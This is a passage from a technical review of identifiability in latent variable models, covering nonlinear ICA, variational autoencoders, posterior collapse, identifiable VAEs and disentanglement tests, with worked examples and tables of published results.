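Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a function of one variable can give each component any continuous distribution. A false solution can therefore match the distributions of the true components exactly. In the Gaussian example, the construction only reproduces the rotation problem of factor analysis, because z depends on the scores through (x₂ − 0.6x₁)/0.8, which is linear. For non-Gaussian scores, the conditional distribution function generally gives a curved solution, which linear ICA excludes but a model with a flexible decoder allows.

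Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999 to any number of variables. Their method takes the percentile of the first variable, then the percentile of the second given the first, and so on, with each variable conditioned on all the earlier ones. The resulting variables are independent and uniformly distributed over the unit cube. Independent components therefore exist for essentially any continuous data, so finding some is no evidence that the data came from independent causes. They are also far from unique, because mixing the variables first generally gives different components. Locatello and colleagues (2019) later used a variation of this argument against unsupervised disentanglement.

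The construction treats the data points as independent draws from one distribution. Time series and auxiliary variables can supply the missing constraints.

### Twisting a Gaussian prior

A VAE's fixed Gaussian prior rules out changes of scale but not much else. Suppose there are two latent coordinates, and rotate each point about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin:

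T(z) = (z₁ cos r − z₂ sin r, z₁ sin r + z₂ cos r), where r = √(z₁² + z₂²).

Points further from the centre turn more, and those near it barely turn, so a straight line through the origin becomes a spiral. The distribution does not change, because a standard Gaussian has the same density everywhere on any circle centred on the origin, and T only rotates each circle in place. So the twisted coordinates are still independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one.

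This makes T an indeterminacy transformation, hidden by the decoder f′(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)), which untwists each point first. The two models predict the same data, with or without noise, but their codes differ:

| Point | Original code | Twisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A | (1, 0) | (0.54, 0.84) |
| Cell B | (2, 0) | (−0.83, 1.82) |
| Cell C | (0, 1) | (−0.84, 0.54) |

The distance between A and B grows from 1 to 1.68. A and C are equally far from the origin, so they turn through the same angle and stay 1.41 apart. A's nearest neighbour is therefore B in the original model and C in the twisted one. B also scores higher than A on the first coordinate before the twist and lower after it. If that coordinate tracked the stage of cell division in the original model, it no longer does in the twisted one.

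In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's terms, a fixed prior leaves only the transformations that preserve it, and an unrestricted decoder allows all of them. The twist is one of infinitely many, because its angle could be any smooth function of r². A plain VAE with an unrestricted decoder therefore cannot determine the coordinates of its codes or the straight-line distances between them. The twist does not change the decoded surface, so it preserves the path lengths that Syrota and colleagues measure along that surface. A real network has finitely many weights and may only approximate f′, but a large enough one could make the difference in fit too small to detect.

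A non-Gaussian prior does not prevent this. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe a similar twist, which they credit to Hyvärinen and Pajunen, for components that are uniform on a cube. The twist rotates each point around a centre inside the cube. The angle depends on the point's distance from the centre and falls to zero before the nearest wall. If the components have other continuous distributions, we can convert each component to its percentile, apply the twist inside the cube and convert back. Because the twist leaves points near the walls in place, knowing the decoder near the edges of the latent space would not determine it in the middle.

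Buchholz and colleagues also proved that every volume-preserving decoder belongs to a continuous family of volume-preserving decoders that give the same data distribution, even when the prior is known. They compare these maps to an incompressible fluid, which keeps its volume when stirred. Requiring the decoder to preserve angles is a much stronger restriction and does lead to identifiability.

One objection is that training may avoid the twisted solutions. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which VAE training tended to produce decoders where small changes in different latent coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. A twist generally destroys this property. This tendency could explain why repeated training runs find similar codes, but it comes from the training procedure and is not evidence that the codes are correct.

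### When the latent variables carry no information

The twist leaves every cell with its own code, but a flexible model can also fit data well with codes that contain no information about the data, a failure known as posterior collapse. The posterior p(z | x) then equals the prior p(z) for every data point, so every cell gets the same distribution of codes. Collapse is especially common when the decoder is powerful. For example, a text decoder that predicts each word from the words before it can learn to produce plausible sentences without using z.

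Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, traced collapse to the model itself. They call a latent variable non-identifiable at a fitted parameter value θ̂ if the likelihood p(x | z; θ̂) of the dataset is the same for every value of z. This is a property of one fitted model, whereas ordinary identifiability compares different parameter values. They proved that the posterior collapses if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable in this sense. The proof uses Bayes' rule:

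p(z | x; θ̂) ∝ p(z) p(x | z; θ̂).

If the likelihood does not depend on z, it cancels when we normalise, so the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the likelihood must be constant in z.

The theorem nearly restates the definition of collapse, but it shows that collapse can occur without neural networks or approximate inference. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a linear Gaussian model similar to factor analysis. They sampled from the exact posterior with a Monte Carlo method instead of using an encoder. As they raised the noise level, the likelihood became flatter and the posterior approached the prior.

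Another of their examples connects collapse to ordinary non-identifiability. They take 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters and fit a model in which a hidden label z, equally likely to be 1 or 2, determines which Gaussian cluster a point is drawn from, and a flexible function f maps that point to the data. One best-fitting solution recovers the true clusters, so each point's label can be inferred from the data. In another, both labels correspond to the same Gaussian, and f alone produces the two clusters, so every point has a 50% chance of having either label. Both solutions have the same likelihood, so we cannot use it to choose between them. If the data had come from a single cluster, the label would have been uninformative even in the true solution.

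Their remedy is to make the decoder injective, so that different latent values always give different distributions of the data. They build it from three injective steps:

- a Brenier map, which is the gradient of a convex function, acting on the latent space
- a matrix that pads the result with zeros up to the dimension of the data
- a second Brenier map acting on the data space

A special type of neural network represents the convex functions. Training uses the usual lower bound. Wang and colleagues prove that the restricted models can produce any data distribution that an ordinary VAE can.

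The table compares their model with an ordinary VAE and with a β-VAE that gives the KL penalty a fifth of its usual weight. The first number is the share of latent coordinates that are active, meaning that their average code varies noticeably between data points. The second is the log-likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better.

| Data | Ordinary VAE | β-VAE | Injective decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
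| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.1; −258.8 | 0.6; −245.3 | 1.0; −242.3 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.02; −862.1 | 0.7; −842.6 | 1.0; −820.3 |
| Yahoo (text) | 0.0; −519.7 | 0.5; −524.4 | 0.8; −519.5 |
| Yelp (text) | 0.0; −635.9 | 0.3; −637.3 | 0.7; −634.2 |

The injective decoder keeps more coordinates active than the ordinary VAE on all four datasets and fits the data no worse. Training it takes more compute because it requires gradients of gradients, and the compute per step may grow with the square of the number of parameters.

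Injectivity rules out exact collapse, but the posterior can still be very close to the prior. Suppose a decoder multiplies a standard Gaussian z by 0.1 and adds noise of variance one. It is injective, yet the posterior variance of z is about 0.99, so we learn almost nothing about a code from its data point. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that identifiable latent variables do not make the whole model identifiable, so cells can have distinct codes even when other codes would also fit.

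### Rival explanations of collapse

Early work attributed posterior collapse to the KL term in the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the objective that VAEs maximise. This term rewards posteriors that stay close to the prior. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) challenged this explanation in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, which analyses VAEs with a linear encoder and decoder. They proved that the ELBO adds no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood's own local maxima can trap training with some latent coordinates unused. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) also concludes that a high-capacity decoder cannot be the general cause, since linear models collapse too.

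The noise level may matter more. Suppose verbal scores have variance 4, and we fit x = az + noise with the noise variance fixed at 5. The model predicts a variance of a² + 5, which is too large even when a = 0, so the best fit ignores z. With a noise variance of 3, the best fit has a² = 1 and uses z. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend this threshold to nonlinear networks. They argue that a VAE collapses completely when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance matrix, which is the variance of the data in their most variable direction. In a test on eight-dimensional Gaussian data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the KL term fell to zero at a noise variance of about 1, as predicted. Li and colleagues call the criterion approximate. It tests only whether the collapsed solution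 is stable under small changes, so a better solution could exist further away.

*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) analyses the training process. For each latent coordinate, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ. The KL term pushes σ towards 1, its value under the prior, with a force of 1/σ − σ. The reconstruction term pushes σ down, because a noisier code is harder to decode. Demisse shows that if the reconstruction force fades fast enough as σ approaches 1, the KL force is stronger near that point. For example, if the reconstruction force were 20(1 − σ)², it would be 5 at σ = 0.5, where the KL force is 1.5, but only 0.05 at σ = 0.95, where the KL force is 0.10. A coordinate that drifts too close to the prior would then never recover. Random sampling makes the problem worse because it discards some of what the encoder has computed, so ignoring the code harms reconstruction less.

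Demisse's solution is to reduce the sampling noise from σ to σ^λ, with λ above 1, while still computing the KL penalty from σ. The number of collapsed coordinates fell from 16 to 1 on black-and-white images of digits, and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot. In another experiment, two models with a powerful image decoder fit the data almost equally well, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but one used 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity for the latent code as the other.

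These accounts are compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, which describes a collapsed model but not how training reached it. They differ on whether an informative solution would have fitted better. In the two-cluster example it would have fitted equally well, so the choice between solutions is a matter of identifiability. An injective decoder is a special case of an ordinary one, so a large enough ordinary VAE could in principle have matched its likelihood, but in the table's image results the ordinary VAE fell short by 16.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 41.8 on Omniglot. This suggests that training had settled on a worse solution in those cases. On the Yahoo text the gap was only 0.2, much closer to a tie. Wang and colleagues also concede that an overly restrictive encoder can collapse even when the exact posterior does not, and their theorem does not cover that case.

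### Binary data and an ambiguity that shrinks

Proofs of non-identifiability do not always say how far apart the equivalent solutions are. The twist can move codes a long way, but in some models the ambiguity is real and yet tiny. In *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions*, from November 2026, Chengyu Cui and Gongjun Xu measure it for p yes-or-no variables, such as the answers to p exam questions. The probability that a student with abilities z answers question j correctly is

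P(X_j = 1 | Z = z) = f(β_j + α_jᵀz).

Here β_j describes how easy the question is, and α_j describes how strongly each ability affects the answer. The link function f is a known increasing curve, such as the logistic function, that turns the sum into a probability. The distribution G of abilities across students is unknown and can have almost any shape. Cui and Xu fix its mean at zero and its covariance at the identity, and they ignore rotations, so any remaining ambiguity can't be explained by shifting, rescaling or rotating the abilities.

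Exact identifiability provably still fails for almost every parameter value. Ten questions have 1,024 possible answer patterns, so the data determine only 1,023 independent probabilities, while the ability distribution G has infinitely many degrees of freedom. In a worked example with a single ability and a Gaussian G, reshaping G between −1 and 1 can hide a small change in how easy one question is. The new distribution can also keep the same mean, variance and higher moments up to any chosen order, so fixing a finite number of moments would not restore identifiability. Even the number of abilities is ambiguous, because a change in G can have the same effect on the data as a weak extra ability.

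However, the possible error shrinks quickly as the test gets longer. Cui and Xu measure the gap between two equivalent solutions by adding the largest difference in any β_j to the largest difference in any product α_iᵀα_j, which rotations leave unchanged. For large enough p, this gap is at most

C exp(−c(log p)²),

where C and c are positive constants. The bound falls faster than any power of p, such as 1/p or 1/p¹⁰. It requires that the parameters stay bounded, that every ability continues to affect the answers as questions are added, and that extreme abilities are rare.

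The proof sets aside a few questions and estimates each student's abilities from the answers to all the others. With many questions this estimate is accurate, so the abilities are almost observed, which leaves little freedom in how they relate to the questions set aside. Successive corrections for the remaining uncertainty then give the fast rate.

For a test of fixed length, non-identifiability means that no estimator can be consistent. But if the numbers of students and questions both grow, an estimator that converges to any one of the equivalent solutions also converges to the truth, up to rotation. Ordinary confidence intervals can also be valid if the ambiguity shrinks faster than the standard error. The distribution of abilities is harder to recover, because the bound on its ambiguity falls only like 1/√p, so halving the bound takes four times as many questions.

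Cui and Xu do not give values for C and c, so a researcher cannot use the bound to judge whether 100 questions are enough. With C = 1 and p = 100, the bound would be 0.12 if c were 0.1, but about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if c were 1. In their simulations with a single ability, the ambiguity was negligible even with six questions. They could multiply all the α_j by a common factor and still match the data exactly only if that factor was within about 10⁻³⁴ of one. The ambiguity was larger with three abilities. They suggest developing diagnostics to measure it for a particular test, and leave open how to build an estimator that is sure to reach one of the equivalent solutions.

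The theorem covers the simplest kind of VAE for binary data, in which the decoder takes a weighted sum of the latent variables and applies a known curve. It does not cover decoders with hidden layers. Twisting the abilities would turn each question's weighted sum into a curved function, which this model does not allow, and each added question is another constraint on false solutions. An unrestricted decoder can untwist the codes before computing anything else, so it can reproduce any number of measurements from them.

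## Proofs of identifiability under added assumptions

A transformation of the latent space that leaves a Gaussian prior unchanged cannot be detected from the data. Such transformations are easier to detect when several datasets share one decoder but their latent variables have different distributions, because the same transformation must be compatible with every prior. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that adding a dataset can remove indeterminacy transformations but never create new ones. The best-known identifiability proofs for deep models rely on using several datasets with different latent distributions. Other proofs need only one dataset but restrict the shape of the prior or the decoder.

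### Subtracting one segment from another

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, gave the first identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA with many components. They divide a time series, such as a recording of brain activity, into segments. They assume that the decoder stays the same and that the components are independent within each segment, but that the components' distributions change between segments. For example, a source in the brain might be quiet in the first minute and active in the second.

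Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended the proof to noisy data and to VAEs. In their model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), the segment label becomes an auxiliary variable u, which could also be a class label or almost any other extra observation. The data are x = f(z) + noise, where the decoder f is injective but otherwise arbitrary. The prior on the n latent variables depends on u:

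p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u) Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ))

Each latent variable has k functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, and the weights λᵢⱼ(u) change with the segment. Q is a fixed factor and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a Gaussian with mean zero and a changing variance σ², the only statistic is T(z) = z², with weight λ = −1/(2σ²).

The proof assumes that two models predict the same data in every segment, then derives how their codes can differ. The first step is to remove the noise. If the noise has a known distribution whose Fourier transform is almost never zero, such as a Gaussian, then two models that make the same predictions with noise also make the same predictions without it.

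Now write g for the inverse of the decoder. With one statistic per latent variable, the log density of a noiseless data point is

log p(x | u) = Σᵢ λᵢ(u) Tᵢ(gᵢ(x)) − log Z(u) + [Σᵢ log Qᵢ(gᵢ(x)) + log |det J_g(x)|].

J_g is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and its determinant accounts for the way the decoder stretches and squeezes space. (A similar volume term replaces it if there are more measurements than latent variables.) For a flexible decoder the bracket could be almost any function of x, but it does not depend on u. Subtracting the log density in a reference segment u₀ therefore cancels it:

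log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)] Tᵢ(gᵢ(x)) − log [Z(u) / Z(u₀)].

The left side depends only on the data, so it is the same for both models. Each further segment gives another equation of this kind. Collect the differences λ(u) − λ(u₀) in a matrix L, with one column per segment, and mark the second model's quantities with a tilde:

Lᵀ T(g(x)) = L̃ᵀ T̃(g̃(x)) + b.

If L is invertible, we can solve for the first model's statistics:

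T(g(x)) = A T̃(g̃(x)) + c,

where A is a matrix and c a constant vector. A nonlinear problem has become a linear one, because the statistics of the two models can differ only by an affine map.

Suppose two brain sources have these variances:

| Segment | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 |

The log density in the first segment minus that in the reference segment is −0.5z₁² + 0.35. An analyst who knew the variances but not the decoder could therefore find z₁² for any data point by comparing the point's density in the two segments. A point with equal density in both must have z₁² = 0.69. Comparing the second segment with the reference segment gives z₂² in the same way.

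If both variances fell together, to 0.5 in the first segment and 0.25 in the second, both comparisons would reveal only z₁² + z₂². The twist preserves that sum, so it would still be an indeterminacy transformation.

The theorem requires nk + 1 segments, including the reference, whose weights vary in enough different ways to make L invertible. Ten latent variables need 11 segments if only their variances change, and 21 if their means change too. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that weights drawn independently at random satisfy the condition with probability one.

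Hyvärinen and Morioka's method, time-contrastive learning, does the subtraction by training a neural network classifier to predict which segment a data point came from. The best possible classifier has to compute the differences in log density between segments, so its last hidden layer contains the statistics T(z), up to an affine map.

### What the theorem leaves open

The matrix A can still mix the latent variables. Hyvärinen and Morioka remove the mixing by applying linear ICA to the learned features. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this step is unnecessary if the decoder is smooth and each latent variable has either at least two statistics or a single non-monotonic one, such as its square.

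The argument for the square is easy to follow with two latent variables. Suppose that A mixes the codes of the second model, so that

z₁² = a z̃₁² + b z̃₂² + c.

Neither a nor b can be negative, because the right side would then be negative for some codes. The left side reaches its minimum along the whole line z₁ = 0. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at the point z̃ = (0, 0). A continuous invertible map cannot send a line to a point, so either a or b is zero, and z₁ corresponds to just one latent variable in the other model. In general, the latent variables are identified up to their order and a separate invertible function of each.

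The proof fails when the latent variables are Gaussian and only their means change across segments. If z has mean μ_u and identity covariance in segment u, then a rotated code Uz has mean Uμ_u and the same covariance, so the model also allows it. This is the rotation problem of factor analysis, and adding segments does not solve it. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes the iVAE with this prior. A biologist who used this model on cells from several drug treatments would need a further assumption to fix the axes.

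The published version of the iVAE paper also claimed identifiability for discrete data, but a corrigendum withdrew the claim because of an error in the proof. The theorem requires an injective map from latent values to data, and no such map exists from a continuous variable to a discrete one. This matters for the cell example because gene sequencing produces counts. Khemakhem and colleagues still report a simulation in which the iVAE recovered 10 latent variables from 100 discrete measurements better than an ordinary VAE did. The ambiguity may be real but tiny, as Cui and Xu found for yes-or-no data, although their model has a simpler decoder and no auxiliary variable.

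### Recovery scores and simulations

Researchers usually measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which requires data whose true latent variables are known. They compute the absolute correlation between every true latent variable and every recovered one, match the two sets one to one to maximize the total, and average over the matched pairs. For example, if z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with the second recovered variable, z₂ has a correlation of −0.8 with the first, and the other two correlations are small, the MCC is 0.85.

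Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Rotating two independent latent variables of equal variance by 45 degrees gives an MCC of 0.71, even though each code is an equal mixture of both. If each code were the cube of one Gaussian latent variable, the MCC would be 0.77. Under the theorem, the cubed codes are a complete success and the rotated codes are a failure, but their scores are almost the same.

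Khemakhem and colleagues simulated five latent variables over 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The variances differed between segments, and a four-layer network mixed the latent variables into five measurements with a little noise. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did much worse, and the iVAE's lead grew with the number of latent variables. The comparison favours the iVAE, since only it received the segment labels. But it shows that training can find the solution under good conditions, which here included 40 segments when the theorem required only six.

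Time-contrastive learning did almost as well on the same kind of data. It failed when Khemakhem and colleagues made the mean of one latent variable change so much between segments that a single measurement was enough to distinguish the segments. The classifier could then identify segments without separating the latent variables. The model was just as identifiable as before, so the failure came from the estimation method. In Hyvärinen and Morioka's 20-component simulations, recovery improved with more segments and got worse as the mixing network gained layers.

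### Testing the assumptions about segments

Some of these assumptions have testable consequences. With 40 segments and five latent variables, the 39 differences in log density must all be combinations of the same five functions and a constant, apart from the effects of noise. Data that broke this pattern would refute the model. With only six segments, five functions can always reproduce the five differences, so no data could break the pattern.

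The data could pass the check even if the decoder changed between segments. If a sensor shifted during the recording, the Jacobian term would differ between segments, and the subtraction would no longer cancel it. The remaining difference would look like a change in the latent variables.

An invertible L also doesn't guarantee that the latent variables can be estimated accurately. Suppose the two variances are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first segment, and 0.5 and 0.495 in the second. L is invertible, so the theorem applies. But only the difference between the two comparisons separates z₂ from z₁, and that difference is about 0.01z₂² plus a constant. An error of 0.01 in the estimated log densities therefore becomes an error of about 1 in z₂², which is as large as its average value in the reference segment.

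The theorem assumes that two models match the data exactly, so it doesn't give the sample size needed in practice. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the iVAE converges to the right equivalence class, but only with unlimited data and an encoder that can represent the true posterior. Their encoder outputs a Gaussian with independent coordinates, but the posterior under a nonlinear decoder usually has a different shape.

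Chang and Kim (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics*, tested recovery on much smaller samples. Their model extends the iVAE to factors that evolve over time. It places the changing prior on the random shocks that drive the factors, and each factor depends only on its own past and its own shocks. They simulated 20 measured series with five factors and only 200 time points, and report these average MCCs over ten runs:

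| Model | Factors that evolve over time | Static factors |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Kim's model | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| iVAE | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.61 | 0.64 |

At this sample size, the iVAE, despite having an identifiability theorem, recovered the latent variables no better than the ordinary VAE on the first kind of data and somewhat worse on the second. Scores varied by 0.06 to 0.09 between runs, so the second difference could be chance.

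### Mixture priors and piecewise-affine decoders

When no auxiliary variable is available, a hidden label can largely take its place, as Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, as if each data point belonged to one of several unobserved groups, and the number of groups can be unknown. Their decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the latent space into regions and applies an affine map in each. Networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, have this form.

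The proof relies on the density of a Gaussian mixture being analytic, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere. In a small region of data space where each point comes from only one latent value and the decoder is affine, the data density equals that of an affinely transformed Gaussian mixture. If two models have the same density on this region, their transformed mixtures are the same everywhere. By a classical theorem, a Gaussian mixture determines its components, so the two priors can differ only by an affine map.

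Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions:

| Prior | Piecewise-affine decoder | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | One-to-one over at least some region, plus a technical condition | The prior, up to an affine map |
| Gaussian mixture | Continuous and injective | The prior and the decoder, up to an affine map |
| Gaussian mixture with independent coordinates within each group, and two groups whose variance ratio differs for every coordinate | Continuous and injective | The prior and the decoder, up to order, scale and shift |

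The condition on variances rules out rotations. Suppose one group of cells has variances 1 and 1, and another has 4 and 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the first group round but gives the second a covariance of 1 between its coordinates (or −1, depending on the direction), which violates the model's assumptions. If the second group had variances 4 and 4, it would also be round, and the rotation would be undetectable. When there are several hidden labels, such as cell type and tissue, a further condition lets the data determine how many labels there are and how many values each can take.

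The decoder has to be one-to-one somewhere. Kivva and colleagues give the example of the decoder f(z) = |z| applied to three equally common groups with the same variance. Groups centred at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as groups centred at −2, 1 and 3, but no affine map turns one set of centres into the other.

The standard VAE is a special case with a single Gaussian group. For this case, the theorem implies that the data determine an injective ReLU decoder up to rotations and reflections. This is compatible with the twist because a ReLU network is piecewise affine and can only approximate a curved twist. Unlimited data would distinguish the approximately twisted decoder from the original, but no fixed sample size is enough for networks of every size.

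The piecewise affine assumption is also hard to check, because the models can approximate any data distribution, so a good fit is no evidence that the true process is piecewise affine. Kivva and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. They acknowledge that ReLU networks and mixture priors are choices about how to estimate a model and may not describe the real process, and they leave sample size and robustness to future work. In 50 simulations with one-layer decoders and two or three groups, the true parameters always gave the uniquely highest likelihood. Some of these runs assumed the wrong number of groups or used a decoder that was not injective, so minor violations of the assumptions need not prevent identification, at least in models this small.

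### Restricting the decoder

Each column of a decoder's Jacobian shows how the data move when one latent variable changes slightly. One proposal, independent mechanism analysis, requires these columns to be perpendicular. The twist violates this requirement. If the original decoder copies the latent values, then in the twisted model, at a distance of 1 from the origin, a step outwards and a step around the circle move the data along lines that meet at 45 degrees.

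A stricter condition is that the decoder is conformal, meaning that it preserves all angles. The columns of its Jacobian are then perpendicular and equally long. Conformality is enough for identifiability. For decoders whose columns are only perpendicular, Buchholz and colleagues rule out some continuous families of false solutions but do not prove that the solution is unique.

Conformality is a severe restriction. When there are as many measurements as latent variables, and at least three of each, the only conformal maps are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescalings and inversions in a sphere. Perpendicularity is easier to satisfy but depends on the units of measurement. Suppose one latent variable moves two measurements by (1, 1) and another moves them by (1, −1), so the two directions are perpendicular. If we record the first measurement in units half the size,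 the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which meet at 53 degrees. We can't determine from the data which units to use. We also can't check the assumption by inspecting a trained decoder, because VAE training tends to produce perpendicular columns.

Sparsity assumptions are easier to interpret. In *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, Moran and Krishnan (2026) assume that each measurement depends on only a few factors and that, as in the linear case, every factor has at least two anchor features that respond to it alone. A factor's two anchors must also respond in the same way, up to a constant multiple, and their response must always rise or always fall as the factor increases.

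Suppose genes A and B are anchors for the same factor, and B responds twice as strongly as A. Then B's covariance with every other gene is twice A's. If A has covariances of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 with three other genes, B has 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. An analyst can therefore look for anchors by searching for proportional rows in the table of covariances. The analyst can also use the anchors to work out how much of the variation is noise. If the covariance between A and B is 1.6, the factor contributes half of that, 0.8, to A's variance. If A's total variance is 1, the other 0.2 is noise.

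Moran and Krishnan prove that, under some further conditions, the data determine the number of factors, which genes depend on which factor, and the distribution of the factors up to order and a separate invertible function of each. The factors need not be Gaussian or independent. A second version of the theorem covers gene counts, which the iVAE proof does not cover.

The anchor assumption is false if no rows in the data are proportional, but proportional rows do not confirm it. If genes A and B both responded to the sum of two factors, their rows would also be proportional, and the analyst would mistake the sum for a single factor. The theorem excludes this case by assumption. A small violation does limited harm. For example, if both genes responded to z₁ + 0.1z₂, with independent factors of equal variance, the recovered factor would have a correlation of 0.995 with z₁.

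The theorem uses the correlations of the whole population. In a finite sample no two rows are exactly proportional, and in practice Moran and Krishnan use a prior that favours sparse connections instead of selecting anchors this way. The prior worked better in their experiments than fixing the anchors directly. For counts, the proof also assumes that the total number of transcripts in each sample is known and fixed, whereas the fitted model estimates it. The theorem therefore does not quite describe the procedure they ran, and the evidence for that procedure comes from simulations. In one, they generated 30 datasets, each with three studies of 1,000 samples, and made every third measurement depend on squared factors. Their method recovered the pattern of connections more accurately than a linear method did.

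Multiple views and interventions also add constraints. Views are different measurements of the same latent value, such as an image and its caption. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that if the latent variables are identifiable from at least one view, they are identifiable in the whole model, so a simple set of clinical measurements could determine the codes for complex genetic data from the same patients. The views must be paired, whereas segments can come from different samples. An intervention, such as suppressing a gene, works more like an extra segment, because it changes the distribution of the latent variables but not the decoder. If the intervention also affects how the instruments respond, the decoder is no longer shared and the argument fails.

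### Strong identifiability and convention

The results so far leave at least the order and scale of the latent variables undetermined. Xi and Bloem-Reddy remove this ambiguity by fixing the priors before training the decoder. If the prior family has K statistics, they need K + 1 segments with suitably different fixed priors. At least one statistic must also take a different value for every latent code.

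Suppose a single latent variable has variance one and a mean fixed at 0 in one segment and 1 in another. An indeterminacy transformation A must preserve both priors. The difference between their log densities at z is z − 0.5, and by the cancellation argument, it must be the same at A(z). So A(z) = z, and the latent variable is identified exactly. With the first segment alone, A(z) = −z would also be possible. Two latent variables need a third segment, for example with means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When the iVAE learns such means instead of fixing them, the latent variables are still undetermined up to a rotation.

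Frozen priors limit which data the model can fit. The KL divergence between the two priors in the example is 0.5, and an injective decoder does not change it. If two noiseless datasets had a divergence of 2, no shared decoder could fit both. Xi and Bloem-Reddy therefore also allow learning the priors for a while before freezing them. They recommend publishing the frozen values with the results.

Identifiability can also be proved from a single dataset, with almost any fixed prior, if the model has as many latent variables as measurements and its decoder is triangular and monotone. Triangular means that the first measurement depends only on z₁, the second only on z₁ and z₂, and so on. Monotone means that each measurement increases with its own latent variable. If two such decoders produce the same data distribution, the transformation between their codes is also triangular and increasing.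 Its first coordinate is an increasing function that preserves the distribution of z₁, so it must leave z₁ unchanged. The same argument then applies to z₂ for each value of z₁, and to every later coordinate, so the two decoders are identical.

Triangular decoders can approximate essentially any continuous distribution, but the uniqueness in this result comes from the order in which we list the tests. With a uniform prior, the unique solution is Darmois's construction, which gives students different codes depending on whether we start with the verbal or the arithmetic score. Both versions fit the scores perfectly, and each is the only solution for its order.

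Uniqueness can therefore be a matter of convention, like setting σ = 1 in the coin model. One way to tell is to ask whether any data could have contradicted the assumption that made the model unique. No continuous distribution of scores could contradict the triangular decoder, so we learn nothing about students by choosing one. Anchor genes and shared decoders have consequences that data can contradict, although data that agree with them don't prove the assumptions true. Many assumptions are partly conventional and partly empirical. Moran and Krishnan, for example, separate factors that all studies share from those specific to one study. A model could store the shared factors separately in every study and fit just as well, so they define a factor as shared if the same set of genes depends on it in every study. This definition is a convention, but which genes depend on each factor is an empirical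 matter.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy require only agreement between research groups, and a shared convention is enough for that. They say the choice of frozen priors is unresolved. If two laboratories learned and froze their own priors, each would have a unique set of codes, but the two sets could still differ by a rotation.

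## Tests on data whose true latent factors are known

Identifiability proofs assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. To see what networks learn in practice, researchers generate data from factors they have chosen, train a model on the data without giving it the factors, and check how well its codes match them.

Most of these tests use small computer-generated images. Shapes3D has 480,000 pictures of an object in a room, one for every combination of six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. dSprites shows a flat shape that varies in form, size, orientation and position. Cars3D shows 183 cars from 96 viewpoints each.

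In a disentangled model, each code responds to a single factor. Besides the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs codes with factors, several scores are meant to measure this. To compute the FactorVAE score, researchers hold one factor fixed across a batch of images and check whether a simple classifier can identify that factor from the codes. For DCI disentanglement, they train a predictor of every factor from the codes and check whether each code matters for predicting only one factor. All of these scores require the true factors, so nobody can compute them for ordinary data.

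### Twelve thousand models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) ran the largest such test in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They first proved that, for any independent prior, infinitely many transformations preserve the prior while making every new coordinate depend on every old one, so no method can guarantee disentanglement from the data alone.

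They then tested whether existing methods disentangle the latent factors anyway, using six variants of the VAE that each add a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The β-VAE, for instance, multiplies the KL term by a constant β, while FactorVAE penalises statistical dependence between the codes. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds per combination, for a total of 12,600 models.

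The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in scores, on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. The averages hide large differences between datasets. This table averages their figures over six disentanglement scores, and penalty strength accounts for the rest of each row:

| Dataset | Variation due to the variant | Variation due to the seed |
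|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB (toys) | 65% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites (painted background) | 63% | 24% |
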